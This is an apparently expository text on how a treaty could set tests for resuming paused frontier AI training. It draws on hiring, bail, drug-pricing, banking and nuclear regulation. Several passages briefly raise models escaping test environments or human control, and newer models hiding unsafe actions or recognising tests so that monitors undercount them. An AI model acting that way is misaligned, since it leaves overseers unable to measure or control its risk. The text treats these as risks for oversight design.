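*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied how well managers use the freedom to override a test result. The data came from 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that graded each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they preferred. Workers hired after the test came in stayed about 25% longer. This mattered to the firms because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

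The researchers then looked at 91,000 hires by 445 managers. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone with a lower grade and passed over someone with a higher one. The average exception rate was 22% of the maximum possible. In the paper's model, a manager values a hire at

(1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*,

where *a* is the worker's value to the firm, *b* is anything else that attracts the manager, and *k* is how much weight the manager gives it. The *b* term covers honest mistakes as well as favouritism. If *k* were zero, managers would make exceptions only when they knew something useful that the test had missed, so managers who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

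Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher than that of others at the same location hired workers who stayed 6–7% less time. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that these workers made up for leaving sooner by producing more per hour. They also compared workers hired as exceptions with applicants whom the same manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. The passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them but only about 4% longer than the yellows, and the second estimate is noisy.

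Managers were not given this freedom at random, and the data don't include job offers, so a manager whose best applicants all turned the job down would look like one who had overruled the test. The result held when the researchers kept only the groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes declined offers a less likely explanation. The study is good evidence that managers overruled the test too often, but it doesn't show that they should never have overruled it. A firm could allow each manager a limited number of exceptions, and Hoffman and colleagues mention later theoretical work in which such a cap is sometimes the best policy.

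### Kentucky's presumption in favour of release

In June 2011 Kentucky adopted something close to a rebuttable presumption based on a number. The state had used an algorithm to score defendants' risk before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. The new law required judges to consider the score when setting bail and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from the default but had to give a reason, according to the slides for *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*.

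In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac calculated that the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation. It rose by only 4 points, from 63% to 67%. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. Exceptional circumstances can't explain departures that frequent, so judges who depart that often probably disagree with the default itself. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by the start of 2016, and that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores or penalised judges who ignored them.

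The law still changed what judges did. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation in 2011, with high-risk cases, which did not. Decisions without money bail became about 50% more common in the low- and moderate-risk group. This is compatible with the small rise in releases, because many defendants pay when bail is set and are released anyway.

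Part of that 50% could have come from judges who had ignored the scores until the law required them to consider them. Albright estimated that judges had already used the scores in about 80% of cases, and adjusted for the rest. Near the cut-off between moderate and high risk, the recommendation by itself made lenient bail 30–40% more common. Most judges already had the information, so Albright thinks the recommendation worked mainly by reducing how much they could be blamed. A judge who followed it can point to the legislature that wrote it if a released defendant commits a crime.

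Albright (2024), an earlier version of the paper, found that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with the same score, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants responded less to it. The Intercept also cites a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. Stevenson told the outlet that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black ones. The label was vague enough to let judges treat the same score differently by race.

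Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in pretrial systems, observed 8 jurisdictions, and found that the pretrial officers who administer the assessments can override them, as judges can. In the running example, the staff who decide whether an action counts as "unauthorised" can similarly influence the unsafe-action rate before any panel sees it.

Judges in another court system made more use of a risk score. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, by Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, compared defendants booked just before and just after the system adopted the score. After the change, judges released more people without money bail, and fewer people stayed in jail before trial. Violent reoffending did not rise, although non-violent reoffending may have risen slightly.

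### The gap between a stated limit and a real one

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which medicines the National Health Service (NHS) should provide. Its committees estimate how much a drug costs for each quality-adjusted life year (QALY) it adds. One QALY is a year of life in full health. For many years NICE's stated range was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and a committee needed a stronger case to approve a drug above that range.

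Dakin, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *The Influence of Cost-effectiveness and Other Factors on NICE Decisions*, analysed all the decisions NICE had published by December 2011. Cost-effectiveness alone correctly predicted 82% of them, and few other variables made a significant difference. But the limit that best fitted the decisions was higher than the official one. They estimated that a drug had a 25% chance of rejection at £27,000 per QALY, 50% at £40,000 and 75% at £52,000. Interpolating between those figures gives a drug at the top of the official range only about a 30% chance of rejection.

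This doesn't prove that the committees were too lenient, because the model left out the severity of the disease, how innovative the drug was and how strong the clinical evidence was, any of which might justify a higher price. The 82% also needs context, because if a body approves nearly everything, always guessing "yes" will predict most of its decisions correctly. NICE now recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates. The researchers found no evidence that the effective limit had changed significantly over time, so a company that studied past decisions could have learned to price its drugs for a limit of around £40,000, whatever the official range was.

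Following a government decision, NICE has since raised its official range to £25,000–£35,000, and it expects the change to add three to five medicines or new uses a year. The UK government (2026) brought regulations into force on March 24 that let ministers direct what the standard threshold should be. Economists estimate that the NHS can produce an extra QALY elsewhere for about £13,000. If they are right, the committees' exceptions and the ministers' revision both moved spending further from the level at which it would do the most good.

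NICE has also turned some recurring exceptions into rules. For drugs that treat ultra-rare diseases, it applies a range of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, because medicines for so few patients are harder to develop and test. Companies can see that allowance in advance and critics can argue about its size. Both are much harder to do when each committee sets its own allowance.

### A buffer that regulators often left at zero

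After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced a countercyclical capital buffer. Regulators make banks hold extra capital while credit is booming, then release it in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. A measure called the credit-to-GDP gap guides them. It compares lending to households and businesses, as a percentage of national income, with its long-run trend. For a gap between 2 and 10 percentage points, the guide sets the buffer at

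2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

of the bank's risk-weighted assets. A gap of 6 points gives 1.25%. Below 2 points the guide gives zero, and above 10 it stays at 2.5%. Regulators can depart from the guide if they explain why, an arrangement that the ECB (2019) calls "guided discretion".

The guide seems to have had little influence in practice. *How Do Regulators Set the Countercyclical Capital Buffer?* (Herz and Keller, 2023) found that the gap was not crucial to regulators' decisions. *From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund) found that European authorities followed neither the Basel guide nor the variables that the European Systemic Risk Board recommends. The same paper calculated that following the guide would have built up enough capital before the 2007–08 crisis. *Releasable and Non-Releasable Capital Buffers in the European Union* (Lagaria, 2021) describes a general "inaction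 bias" among member states before the pandemic. According to the IMF's *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, many countries had no buffer to release when COVID-19 arrived.

The number itself was often part of the problem, so regulators would not always have done better by following it. The IMF paper notes that the gap can stay negative for long periods, especially after a credit boom, because the boom also raises the calculated trend. Suppose credit climbs from 100% to 160% of national income, then falls back to 130%. If the trend is still at 145%, the gap is −15 points, and a regulator who leaves the buffer at zero is following the guide, even if lending has started to grow dangerously fast again. Schüler, writing for Germany's Bundesbank, concluded that the indicator may promote the inaction bias it was supposed to curb.

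Some regulators did better by overriding the credit gap. The Bank of England set a buffer of 1% even though Britain's credit gap was well below zero, so it had something to release in March 2020. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020), who compared 33 countries, report that the number of countries with a positive buffer had risen significantly before the pandemic, and that many then released theirs. The Bank of England overrode the indicator in the direction of caution, to correct for a known fault that affected every country coming out of a boom.

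Expert judgment has also helped in other fields. Economists who studied bail decisions in one US court system found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to use more of the relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to dramatic recent events. Hoffman and colleagues cite Li and Agha (2015), who found that reviewers of scientific proposals could detect signs of quality that applicants' CVs and publication records missed. These reviewers resemble a panel of AI experts more than the hiring managers do, which gives some reason to hope that the panel could improve on a number.

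### Whether having to give reasons changes decisions

Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for departing from the default, but the median judge still departed from it about two-thirds of the time. NICE's committees also have to explain their decisions, and they followed the stated number more closely. The duty to explain may have mattered more at NICE because NICE publishes its reasoning and drug companies can appeal, whereas bail judges decide in minutes and nobody oversees their use of the scores. But NICE and Kentucky's courts differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of giving reasons. Kentucky's results alone can't isolate it either, because the same law introduced both the default and the duty to explain departures from it.

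A medical trial gives cleaner evidence. Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned US primary care practices to different ways of discouraging antibiotics for illnesses they don't help, such as colds. In one group, doctors who wanted to prescribe one anyway had to either type a justification into the patient's record or let the record show that there was none. Over 18 months, unnecessary prescribing fell from 23% of visits to 5% in this group and from 24% to 13% in the comparison practices, so the requirement seems to account for about 7 points of the drop. After the requirement ended, prescribing rose again, and most of the difference between the groups had disappeared within a year.

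Asking people for written reasons can therefore change what they do, at least while the requests continue. The antibiotic case was unusually favourable, however, because a doctor will struggle to think of an acceptable reason for prescribing an antibiotic for a cold. An expert panel assessing a frontier model can nearly always find something to write in support of the decision it prefers.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological experiments on accountability in 1999 and found that people think most self-critically if they know before forming a view that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know. People who have already committed themselves to a view tend to look for arguments to defend it. A resumption treaty could therefore have each panel member write down a provisional judgment and the reasons for it before the panel meets,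 for outside experts to read later. If members instead vote first and ask staff to draft the reasons, the written reasons probably won't have influenced the decision.

### What carries over to a decision about AI training

Hoffman and colleagues could detect a 6–7% difference between managers because they had tens of thousands of hires to study. A panel on AI training might decide two cases a year. Suppose a good panel's overrides are right 80% of the time and a bad panel's are right half the time. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about 18 overrides with known outcomes, and a panel would need at least 13 correct ones to be judged good. At two overrides a year, that would take nine years, and the panel's members and the models will have changed long before then.

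Many of the outcomes would also stay unknown. If the panel refuses to let training resume, nobody learns whether the larger model would have been safe. Bail researchers have the same problem, because they can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date. The comparison with passed-over applicants suggests a partial remedy. If a panel refuses a model and a later panel approves it without major changes, the model's behaviour in the resumed run is weak evidence about whether the refusal was a mistake. The evidence is weak because a run without incident doesn't prove that there was no danger.

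A numerical floor for AI training also lacks the track record that made Meehl's formulas worth following. Researchers fit such formulas to past outcomes. Albright mentions a widely used pretrial score whose designers derived its weights from 750,000 observations. *Presumptive Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Slobogin, 2023) argues that a score should usually determine the pretrial outcome because it is likely to be more accurate than a judge, but limits this to well-validated instruments. Nobody has validated a limit of 1 unsafe action in 10,000 tasks against a record of AI catastrophes, and doing so would require such catastrophes to have happened. The evidence that formulas predict more accurately than experts is therefore a poor argument for letting training resume whenever a model meets the floor.

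Experts who may override a number could overuse that power by arguing that every frontier model is unique, so no statistic applies to it. The psychologist Gordon Allport made a similar objection in the 1940s. He denied that a delinquent had an 80% chance of reoffending just because 80% of delinquents from similar homes did. But unless an observer can name a relevant difference, the group's rate is usually the best estimate available. A panel that thinks a model is exceptional should therefore have to identify the specific difference that makes the statistic a poor guide.

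When experts see exceptions that aren't there, the harm depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the cinema example, the observer's overrides corrected 20 errors and introduced 89. Suppose the same figures apply to 1,000 models that meet the floor, reviewed by a panel that can only refuse resumption. The panel prevents 20 false resumptions and causes 89 false holds. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it does more harm than good. But if a false resumption is 8 times as bad as a false hold, the panel is worth having, because it prevents harm equal to 160 false holds and causes 89. Experts who override too often are therefore much less of a problem when they can only add caution, provided that false holds really are that much less harmful.

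Albright's explanation for Kentucky probably applies to AI too, because it depends on how people respond to blame and doesn't require many cases. A panel that approves a model which meets the floor can blame the floor if something goes wrong. If it refuses, it has to defend a costly decision alone, when the developer's score seems to justify approval. The panel may then approve models it would have refused if it hadn't seen a pass mark. Negotiators can reduce this effect by describing a model that meets the floor as "eligible for review", never as "presumed safe" or "recommended". They could also have the panel test the model and record a provisional view before it sees the developer's score.

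The inaction bias in banking is harder to apply to resumption tests. Regulators who did nothing left the buffer at zero, the less cautious choice, whereas a panel that does nothing keeps training paused. If panels share the regulators' reluctance to act, they will cause false holds, though the commercial and political pressure to resume is likely to be far greater than any pressure regulators faced to raise a buffer. Where training restarts automatically unless an agency objects, both reluctance to act and pressure to resume favour restarting, so the Basel record is a reason to worry about such a rule.

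Dakin and colleagues needed many decisions to work out NICE's real limit, and nobody will have enough resumption decisions to do the same for an AI panel. Each time the panel approves a model, it could instead publish the highest unsafe-action rate it would have accepted, given the rest of the evidence. If it approves a rate of 0.4 in 10,000 and states that it would have refused anything above 0.5, the limit in practice is 0.5 in 10,000 rather than the treaty's official 1 in 10,000, and the next developer should know that before applying.

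## Relative and absolute baselines

The running example's limit of 1 in 10,000 is an absolute baseline, because it stays the same however other models perform. Negotiators could instead set a relative baseline, which requires a model to be no worse than something else, such as the models already in use. A relative test is easier to agree on, since nobody has to state how much danger is acceptable. But it allows a model to be as dangerous as whatever it is compared with.

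### Four things to compare a model with

A rule of "no worse than existing models" permits whatever level of danger those models already pose, even if nobody decided to accept it. If the treaty doesn't name a particular model, a developer can choose the most dangerous one on the market as its baseline. A new model may also add to the danger from older ones instead of replacing it, so two equally risky models in use at once could roughly double the risk.

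A developer could meet a rule of "no worse than before the pause" on the first day of the pause by changing nothing. Somebody halted training because they thought the situation before the pause was too dangerous, so the rule has to require an improvement and specify how large. OpenAI's condition in September 2026, that it have additional safeguards in place, required an improvement but did not specify how large.

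The third comparison is with what people can do using other tools. A "no worse" rule would permit a model that gives detailed help with a biological weapon if textbooks, search engines and other models already give as much help.

The last comparison is with human ability. Suppose a software engineer takes an unauthorised step once in 10,000 tasks and finishes 20 tasks a day. That is about one unauthorised step every two years. A model with the same error rate that does a million tasks a day takes 100 unauthorised steps a day. Copies of a model also share its flaws, so they can all make the same mistake at once, which is much less likely among engineers. A comparison per task is therefore too lenient for a model that does far more work than the people it is compared with. A comparison with older models is also too lenient if the new model does more work or can do more damage with each unsafe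 action.

### How small steps add up

Suppose a treaty lets each generation of models be up to 10% riskier than the last. After *n* generations with a margin of *m*, the risk can reach

(1 + *m*)ⁿ

times its original level. With a 10% margin, it more than doubles by the eighth generation and reaches about 2.6 times the original by the tenth, although every model passed. To keep the total increase over ten generations to 10%, the treaty could allow each one an increase of only about 1%.

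Drug regulators call a version of this problem biocreep. A company can win approval for a drug by showing that it is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each new drug is slightly worse and becomes the comparison for the next, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that barely works. The US Food and Drug Administration therefore expects companies to base the margin on how much better the existing drug is than a placebo, which doesn't get worse from one generation to the next.

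Drift can happen even if the treaty allows no margin, because tests are noisy. Suppose the old model takes an unsafe action in 100 of a million tasks, and the new model's underlying rate is 20% higher, so it will probably take one in about 120. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size. A panel that blocks only a statistically significant deterioration would approve the new model more often than not, and ten such steps would multiply the risk by about 6.

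The panel can avoid this by making the developer show that the new model is at most 10% worse, but that takes a lot of testing. If both models have an underlying rate *p*, a developer that wants an 80% chance of showing this with 95% confidence has to run about

*n* = (1.64 + 0.84)² × 2*p* / (0.1*p*)²

tasks on each. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is about 12 million tasks per model, or 400 times the 30,000 clean tasks that can support the absolute limit. A relative test with a tight margin is thus easy to write down and expensive to apply.

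### Limits that nobody can estimate

An absolute limit stays fixed, but it may depend on a probability that nobody can estimate. Suppose a treaty allows a training run only if its chance of causing a catastrophe is below 1 in a million. To support that claim from experience alone, developers would need about 3 million comparable runs without a catastrophe.

Engineers get around this by breaking a system into parts. If each of three independent backup systems on an aircraft fails in 1 of every 1,000 flight hours, all three fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. That is the limit in the US aviation guidance that Koessler and colleagues cite. But a shared fault that disables all three once in a million hours would make the true failure rate about a thousand times higher. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. OpenAI attributed its doubts about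 the rigour of AI safety cases to the "emergent complexity" that appears at each new level of capability.

Some risk limits are relative and hard to estimate. To apply Koessler and colleagues' example of a limit on added cybercrime damage, a developer has to estimate the chance of that damage with and without its system. Whoever sets the limit must also decide how to weigh harms against benefits and how much the cost of precautions should count. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make those choices.

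The limit in the running example is absolute, but testers can check it because it concerns behaviour they can count. Nobody knows, though, how many unsafe actions it takes to cause a catastrophe. A model that does a million tasks a day and acts unsafely in 1 in 10,000 of them takes 100 unsafe actions a day. If one unsafe action in a million is catastrophic, there would be a catastrophe about every 27 years. If one in 10,000 is, there would be one about every 100 days. At present, negotiators probably can't set a single numerical limit that is both measurable and directly about catastrophe.

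### Lifting pandemic restrictions

On April 16, 2020, the White House published guidelines for lifting COVID-19 restrictions in three phases. To begin, a state or region was meant to see reported symptoms fall over 14 days, along with either documented cases or the share of tests that were positive. The guidelines didn't specify how low cases had to be.

Suppose a region of a million people has 500 new cases a day, and the number falls by 2% a day. After two weeks, it has about 377 new cases a day and meets the criterion for cases, even though it recorded about 280 cases per 100,000 people in the past seven days. Another region of the same size, where daily cases rise from one to two, fails the criterion with only about 1 case per 100,000 people a week.

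Germany's federal and state governments agreed on an absolute limit that May. A district with more than 50 new infections per 100,000 residents in seven days had to bring back restrictions, partly because local health offices would struggle to trace contacts above that level. When the first region in the example met the American criterion, its infection rate would have been more than five times the German limit.

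The trend is still useful. A district at 40 cases per 100,000 whose cases double every week is under the German limit today but will be well over it next week. The US guidelines also contained something close to an absolute requirement, that hospitals be able to treat all patients without resorting to crisis care. The guidelines were only advice, and many states began to reopen in May without meeting them, so the summer surge is poor evidence about how well the criteria would have worked.

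The German limit had a different weakness. Once most older people had been vaccinated, a given number of infections led to far fewer hospital admissions, and in September 2021 Germany made admissions its main measure. A limit on unsafe actions could become outdated in the same way if each action comes to do more or less harm.

A resumption test that required only a falling unsafe-action rate would repeat the American problem. A developer could halve its rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 and still have a rate 50 times the limit in the running example.

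### How US nuclear regulation combines the two

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses both kinds of baseline when the owner of a reactor wants to change its licensing basis, the set of requirements that the plant operates under. The main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that damage the core. Owners calculate it with a probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the chances of many separate failures. Under the NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, the increase that an owner may propose depends on the plant's total:

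| Region | Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor year | Condition on the plant's total |
|---|---|---|
| III | Less than 1 in a million | None, but if the total seems to be well above 100 in a million, the focus should be on reducing it |
| II | 1 to 10 in a million | The owner must reasonably show that it is below 100 in a million |
| I | More than 10 in a million | The NRC would not normally consider the change |

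The owner must also meet a second set of guidelines, for accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can take protective action. Each figure in this set is one-tenth of the corresponding figure in the first.

Suppose a plant with a total of 40 in a million wants to test some of its valves less often, and the owner calculates that this would add 5 in a million. The NRC will consider the change because the increase falls in Region II and the new total would be 45. It will not normally consider the same change at a plant with a total of 300, because that total is too high for Region II. If the second owner proposes a milder version that adds only 0.5 in a million, the increase falls in Region III and the NRC could consider it, but the owner might have to explain why they shouldn't reduce the plant's total instead.

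The condition on the total limits how far repeated changes can raise it. The first plant could make 11 changes of 5 in a million each and reach 95, but a twelfth would bring it to 100 and no longer qualify. Region III limits this less strictly, since 67 changes of 0.9 in a million each would take the plant past 100 while every change stayed within the region. The NRC therefore expects decisions to consider the cumulative effect of changes, and it asks owners whose figures approach the guidelines to report the effect of earlier changes.

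The figures address only one of the NRC's five principles. The change must also comply with existing regulations, keep sufficient safety margins, preserve several layers of defence and come with a plan for monitoring its effects. The layers of defence partly guard against failures nobody has foreseen, which a risk assessment can't include. The NRC calls the numerical results "one input into the decisionmaking" and describes the lines between regions as "intentionally blurry". An owner whose figures fall in Region I can argue that the NRC should treat the change as Region II, for example because the calculation was too pessimistic.

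The ceiling of 100 in a million is therefore closer to a rebuttable presumption than to a hard floor, but only the NRC can make exceptions. Where owners may approve their own changes, they must apply to the NRC if their figures exceed the guidelines. The same division would be sensible for AI training, with some discretion for the panel and none for the developer.

The NRC also limits what owners can trade off. An owner that combines several changes in one request shouldn't offset added risk from more likely kinds of accidents with reduced risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. An AI developer might similarly want to offset more frequent escapes from its test environments with fewer failures in an unlikely scenario, and the panel should not allow this.

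The nuclear model may not transfer well, because reactor owners have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, and AI developers have no equivalent. Even with those records, the NRC accepts that assessments can't explicitly include some factors, such as the influence of organisational performance. At the ceiling of 100 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one accident a century. By 2011, commercial reactors worldwide had had at least five severe ones in roughly 15,000 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three units at Fukushima. That is about 330 per million reactor-years, more than three times the ceiling. The comparison is rough, since many of those reactors had designs that American regulators would never have licensed, but it is a reason not to rely on calculated totals alone.

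The NRC's slides on a rule it proposed in 2026 describe letting owners use risk calculations to show that a change causes "no more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of accidents. This test is relative, so many minimal increases can add up to a large one unless another rule limits the total.

### "Significant uplift" over other tools

AI companies already use relative baselines to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, found that members' frameworks shared a core threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them. This added help is called uplift. Crossing the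 threshold triggers further assessment or stronger safeguards. A resumption test that covered misuse would need a similar comparison with the safeguards switched on.

The Forum accepts that the frameworks don't define "significant", so each developer must use its own judgment. The companies also chose different baselines. In May 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, and Amazon used other publicly available research or tools without fixing a year. Some of these wordings may have changed since then. Google DeepMind (2025), for instance, updated its framework in April 2026 to add a new set of capability levels.

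The choice of baseline year can decide the result. Suppose 2% of novices can complete the hardest steps with the tools of 2021, 10% can with everything available in 2026, and 12% can if they also have the new model. Success with the model is six times as likely as in the 2021 baseline, which almost anyone would call a significant increase, but only a fifth more likely than in the 2026 baseline.

The Forum sees a case for each baseline. A fixed year prevents a "shifting goalpost", where every model looks like a small step because other tools have also improved, but it may become too inflexible as the wider risk changes. The panel can use the 2026 comparison to estimate how much harm it would prevent by keeping this model on hold, and the 2021 comparison to see how far the danger has risen since before modern AI. If five models in a row each add 2 percentage points to the novices' chance of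 success, that chance doubles from 10% to 20%, yet a panel that uses only the moving baseline may never object.

Another flaw of a moving baseline is that it counts a developer's own earlier models among the "other tools". The panel could instead count only what nobody can now withdraw, such as published papers and models that people have already downloaded. It would leave out models on a developer's own servers, because the developer could still switch those off or restrict them. A fixed baseline is hard to use in practice, because researchers have to find novices and limit them to the tools of 2021, and by now many novices will have learned some of what they know from AI.

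OpenAI's 2025 framework also uses a fixed baseline year for AI that improves itself. One sign of the Critical level is that a model causes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and sustains this for several months. If research speed doubled every year from 2024, it would be eight times the 2024 pace by 2027, well past the fivefold threshold. If each year were instead compared with the one before, the increase would always be twofold and would never reach the threshold.

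### When a rival has weaker safeguards

The same framework lets OpenAI require weaker safeguards in a given area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there and doesn't protect it comparably. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust its own safeguards only on three conditions:

- It judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
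- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, so it may change or drop the clause. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar provision because Anthropic reasoned that it would add little risk if a rival had already created the danger. Anthropic has since rewritten that policy.

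The third condition stops two companies from weakening their safeguards without limit in response to each other, because neither may fall to the other's level. But a careful company could still drop almost to the level of the least careful one. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could go down to 61% and still be more protective than the rival.

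Whether that would meet the first condition depends on how far the same attempts get past both companies' safeguards. If every attempt that gets past OpenAI's weaker safeguards would also get past the rival's, the attacker's chance of success stays at 40%. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, an attacker who tries both models succeeds about 41% of the time with OpenAI's strict safeguards (1 − 0.6 × 0.99) and about 63% with its weaker ones (1 − 0.6 × 0.61). A panel would need evidence about this overlap before it accepted that the extra risk was small.

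The reasoning behind such clauses is weaker still for models that might escape human control. Someone who can already get instructions for a weapon from one model gains little from being able to get them from another, but each additional model that might escape adds to the chance of an escape, however careless the first developer was.

A competitor clause in a resumption test would let one defector end the pause for everyone. Governments may have good reasons to resume after a rival breaks the rules, such as the fear that a reckless developer will gain a decisive lead, but the violation doesn't make the paused model safer. Governments should weigh those reasons separately from the safety test, for example under a withdrawal clause like the one Finke proposes. The panel can then report honestly that a model is unsafe, while governments take responsibility for any decision to resume despite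 that finding.

### Limits relative to people

Constantin reports that the limits in OpenAI's November proposal could loosen as safety methods improve and also as human abilities grow. OpenAI thinks society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

This baseline could rise quickly if "people" includes people who use AI. Suppose the rule lets a new model be 20% more capable than people with the best permitted tools, and each new model raises its users to its own level. Each generation could then be 20% more capable than the last, and the tenth would be about six times as capable as people were at the start. This calculation treats capability as a single scale, which is doubtful. Comparing models with people who have no AI, or only the tools of a fixed year, would stop new models from raising the baseline and make the limit much stricter.

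### What the panel has to decide

Any relative test needs a comparison group, a date on which to freeze it and an acceptable margin. The main choices are:

| Baseline | Comparison group | Date | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models | The safest, a typical one or the most dangerous, and whether the developer's own models count | The start of the pause or the day of each application | Preferably none, since any allowance compounds |
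| Position before the pause | The paused model alone, or also the safeguards around it | The last day before the pause | A required improvement, such as half the earlier rate |
| Other tools | Which tools count, and how skilled their users are | A fixed year, or whatever nobody can withdraw today | How much extra success is "significant" |
| Human ability | Typical workers, experts or whole organisations, with or without AI | A fixed year, if they may use AI | How far a model may exceed them, or how many errors it may make in total |

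Negotiators should settle as many details of the baseline as they can before anyone sees a result. A panel that can choose afterwards among three comparison groups, two dates and two margins has 12 versions of the test. If an unsafe model had a 20% chance of passing each version and the versions were independent, it would have a 93% chance of passing at least one. In practice the versions would overlap heavily, so the chance would be lower, but a panel under pressure would still have a good chance of finding a comparison that supports approval.

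### Pairing a relative test with a ceiling

In the running example, the numerical floor on safety is a ceiling on the unsafe-action rate. A paired test requires the new model's rate to be no higher than the smaller of *r*(1 + *m*) and *L*, where *r* is the last approved model's rate, *m* is the margin and *L* is the ceiling.

Suppose the last approved model had a rate of 0.4 in 10,000, the margin is 10% and the ceiling is 1 in 10,000. With the ceiling alone, the next model could have a rate two and a half times as high and still pass. With the relative test alone, the rate could rise by 10% every generation without limit. Under the paired test, the next model's rate can't exceed 0.44 in 10,000, and after nine increases of the full 10% the rate would be 0.94, just below the ceiling. The treaty could also copy the NRC and shrink the margin as the rate nears the ceiling, for instance by allowing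 no increase above 0.5 in 10,000.

Requiring each model to match the best score so far, with no margin, would prevent drift but produce many false holds, because the best score is partly luck. If ten equally safe models each take an average of 100 unsafe actions in a million tasks, the luckiest will typically record about 85. An equally safe eleventh model would miss that mark more than nine times in ten.

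A better supplement is to keep one reference model, such as the last one from before the pause, and test every later model against it. This stops drift because the reference never changes. It also helps when testers replace easy tasks with harder ones, which makes an old limit of 1 in 10,000 hard to interpret. If the reference model fails 8 in 10,000 of the new tasks and the candidate fails 4, the candidate's failure rate on that test is half the reference model's. Some measurement errors also cancel out. If a monitor misses 23% of each model's unsafe actions, both measured rates are too low but their ratio is unchanged.

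The errors don't cancel if the newer model is better at hiding what it does or at recognising tests. The relative test and the ceiling then fail together, because both use the same measured rate. Pairing them protects against drift and sudden deterioration but offers little protection against a misleading measurement. The treaty could reduce this weakness by basing the ceiling on different evidence, such as the number of serious incidents per month across all of the developer's internal use. However, that number would also rise if the developer ran a model of the same quality on ten times as many tasks.

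The most defensible test for a first treaty probably combines a hard ceiling on something testers can count with a required improvement over the reference model. Nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe, so the treaty should leave it out of the numerical part and require the panel to assess it and give reasons.

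## Dual-key arrangements

A panel can follow a good mandate, explain itself well and still be wrong. Negotiators who want more protection can choose a dual-key arrangement, which requires each of two separate bodies to approve before training resumes. The term comes from nuclear weapons. A British officer and an American officer each had to turn a key to launch any of the Thor missiles stationed in Britain from the late 1950s to 1963, so neither country could fire one alone.

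In the running example, a model that met the floor might need approval from both the expert panel and a council of governments. Two people on one committee wouldn't provide the same check, because they would share evidence and staff, and whoever controlled the committee's appointments would influence both votes. If a developer could instead appeal one body's refusal to the other, it would need only one of them to agree with it. METR's reviews of Anthropic weren't a second key, because the company could keep training whatever METR concluded.

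Finke mentions proposals for more literal keys, in which states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can halt AI development by withholding its key. These keys enforce a decision, whereas a dual-key arrangement determines who makes it. A treaty could include either without the other. Withholding a physical key may also cause more collateral damage, since the hardware that trains new models can run older ones that hospitals and banks rely on.

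### What a second approval buys

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared rules of this kind in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In their model, fallible evaluators screen a mix of good and bad projects. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if both evaluators approve it. In a "polyarchy", a project that one evaluator rejects can go to the other, so one approval is enough. If each evaluator independently approves a given kind of project with probability *f*, a hierarchy approves it with probability *f*² and a polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)².

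A dual-key arrangement is a hierarchy, and a right to appeal against refusals creates a polyarchy. Suppose two bodies are each as good as the panel in the earlier illustration, which approved 20% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones:

| Rule | Unsafe models approved | Safe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 20% | 85% |
| Both must approve | 4% | 72% |
| Either may approve | 36% | 98% |

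Requiring both approvals reduces false resumptions and increases false holds, because *f*² is smaller than *f* for any *f* between 0 and 1. Here it prevents 16 false resumptions for every 100 unsafe models and causes about 13 extra false holds for every 100 safe ones.

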